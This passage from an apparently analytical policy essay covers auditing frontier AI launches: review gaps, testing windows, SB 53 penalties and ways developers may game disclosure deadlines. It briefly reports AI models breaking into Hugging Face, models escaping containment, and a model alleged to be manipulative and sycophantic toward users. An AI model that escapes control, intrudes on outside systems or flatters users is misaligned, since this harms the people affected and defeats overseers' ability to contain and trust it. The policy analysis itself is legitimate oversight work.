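The older laws may have suited the case better. KQED notes that SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the state is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, whereas SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million.

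A comparison of dates would not have warned anyone about the attack on Hugging Face. In its card for GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July, OpenAI wrote that the model had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. Twelve days later, the company announced that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. The card may still have been accurate, since the unreleased model may have carried out most of the attack. Outsiders could not compare dates for that model because it had no public release date.

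### Rushed reviews

A positive review gap also does not show how long the review took. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test the company's models, compared with several months previously. OpenAI attributed the shorter times partly to automated testing.

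Neither report showed that a launch came before its approval. An auditor can detect a rushed review by measuring the testing window, which runs from the day testers receive the final version to the sign-off date. Suppose testers get one model 40 days before sign-off and another 4 days before, and both launch 2 days after sign-off. The review gap is 2 days for both, but the first model had ten times as much testing time.

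A short window does not prove that the tests were poor. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. About 5,800 chips could do that in five days. But extra chips can't speed up an expert who needs three weeks to try a new kind of attack.

Developers also test earlier versions during training, so a short period for testing the final version may follow months of useful work. Auditors should record when testing began on any version and when testers got the final one, and ask what changed in between.

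More time for testing would not help if testers were looking for the wrong problem. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in November 2025 claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely and ignored internal warnings that the model was psychologically manipulative and dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. If the allegations are true, a longer search for cyber or weapons risks would probably not have prevented the harm.

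### How checking dates affects developers

If watchdogs and regulators punish lateness, developers will try to avoid it, and the easiest ways may not make models safer. A company can publish a six-page card on launch day instead of a sixty-page card a week later. It can call a launch "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or decide that a model is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

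A company can also delay its determination, which postpones the deadline under a rule like Anthropic's 30-day one for internal models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described a similar problem with its old promise to pause. In an account that Gallagher quotes, he said the promise created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

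Companies can respond to SB 53 by promising less. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic fully complied with the framework, but that would be weak evidence of how safe its models were.

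Developers who disclose the most may also face the most scrutiny. Midas could challenge the GPT-5.3-Codex launch only because OpenAI had published a detailed framework, rated the model High and explained how it interpreted the rule. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. If journalists and regulators pursue only disclosed incidents, companies are safer not disclosing them.

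One argument against this worry in OpenAI's case is that Bonta accuses the company of disclosing too little. Publishing all 80 or more incidents would have removed that part of the complaint, though it would also have given the state more evidence for the rest.

Without checks, we have to trust the companies, and a rule that nobody checks is of little use. Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card after weeks of questions from journalists and campaigners. The stock option studies also support checking dates, even if some developers respond by gaming the rules, because they found few signs of backdating when companies filed promptly.

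Fines under SB 53 are probably too small to cause much gaming by themselves. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about 26 minutes. But Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document for the law, so companies seem to care about legal exposure for other reasons, such as lawsuits and their reputations.

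Gallagher proposes that companies stop writing the rules that auditors check them against. In US financial reporting, an expert nonprofit sets the accounting standards under the oversight of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods for achieving them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, counters that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so SB 53's flexibility may be a strength.

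Gallagher's remedy would take years to set up, but watchdogs can reduce the distortions now. They should rank a missing card below a late one, and read each card's contents before praising its date. They should credit a company that reports its own exception, and be cautious about a company that reports none and publishes little else. Lawmakers can start deadlines from events that are hard to postpone on paper, such as the first outside access to a model, instead of from a company's own conclusions.

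### Whether to tolerate short delays

Short delays are easier to justify for documents than for approvals. Staff who write a card during the last days of testing may make mistakes or leave out late results, so a few extra days could make the card more useful. A company also has less reason to publish a thin document if it knows it will not be condemned for a three-day delay. The EU Code of Practice makes a similar allowance for reports to the regulator.

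The case against a grace period is that the developer chooses the launch date and can wait if the card isn't ready. Many people try a new model in its first days, before they can read about its limits, and companies may come to treat the end of the grace period as the real deadline.

A reasonable compromise would be to require a short document at launch with the main test results, the risk ratings and the reasons for the decision, and to allow about a week for the details. A company that has finished its review should already have this information, so being unable to publish it at launch would suggest that the review was incomplete.

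Approvals should have no grace period outside a defined emergency procedure. A card that is a week late can still help people use the model more safely for months, but a committee that meets a week after launch can't prevent harm that occurred in that week. A company that often needs a few more days to approve models should schedule reviews earlier or launches later.

Even when a rule allows a delay for documents, watchdogs should publish the lag in days. A company that uses all seven allowed days for every model is treating them as part of its schedule, and a table that said only "on time" would not show that.
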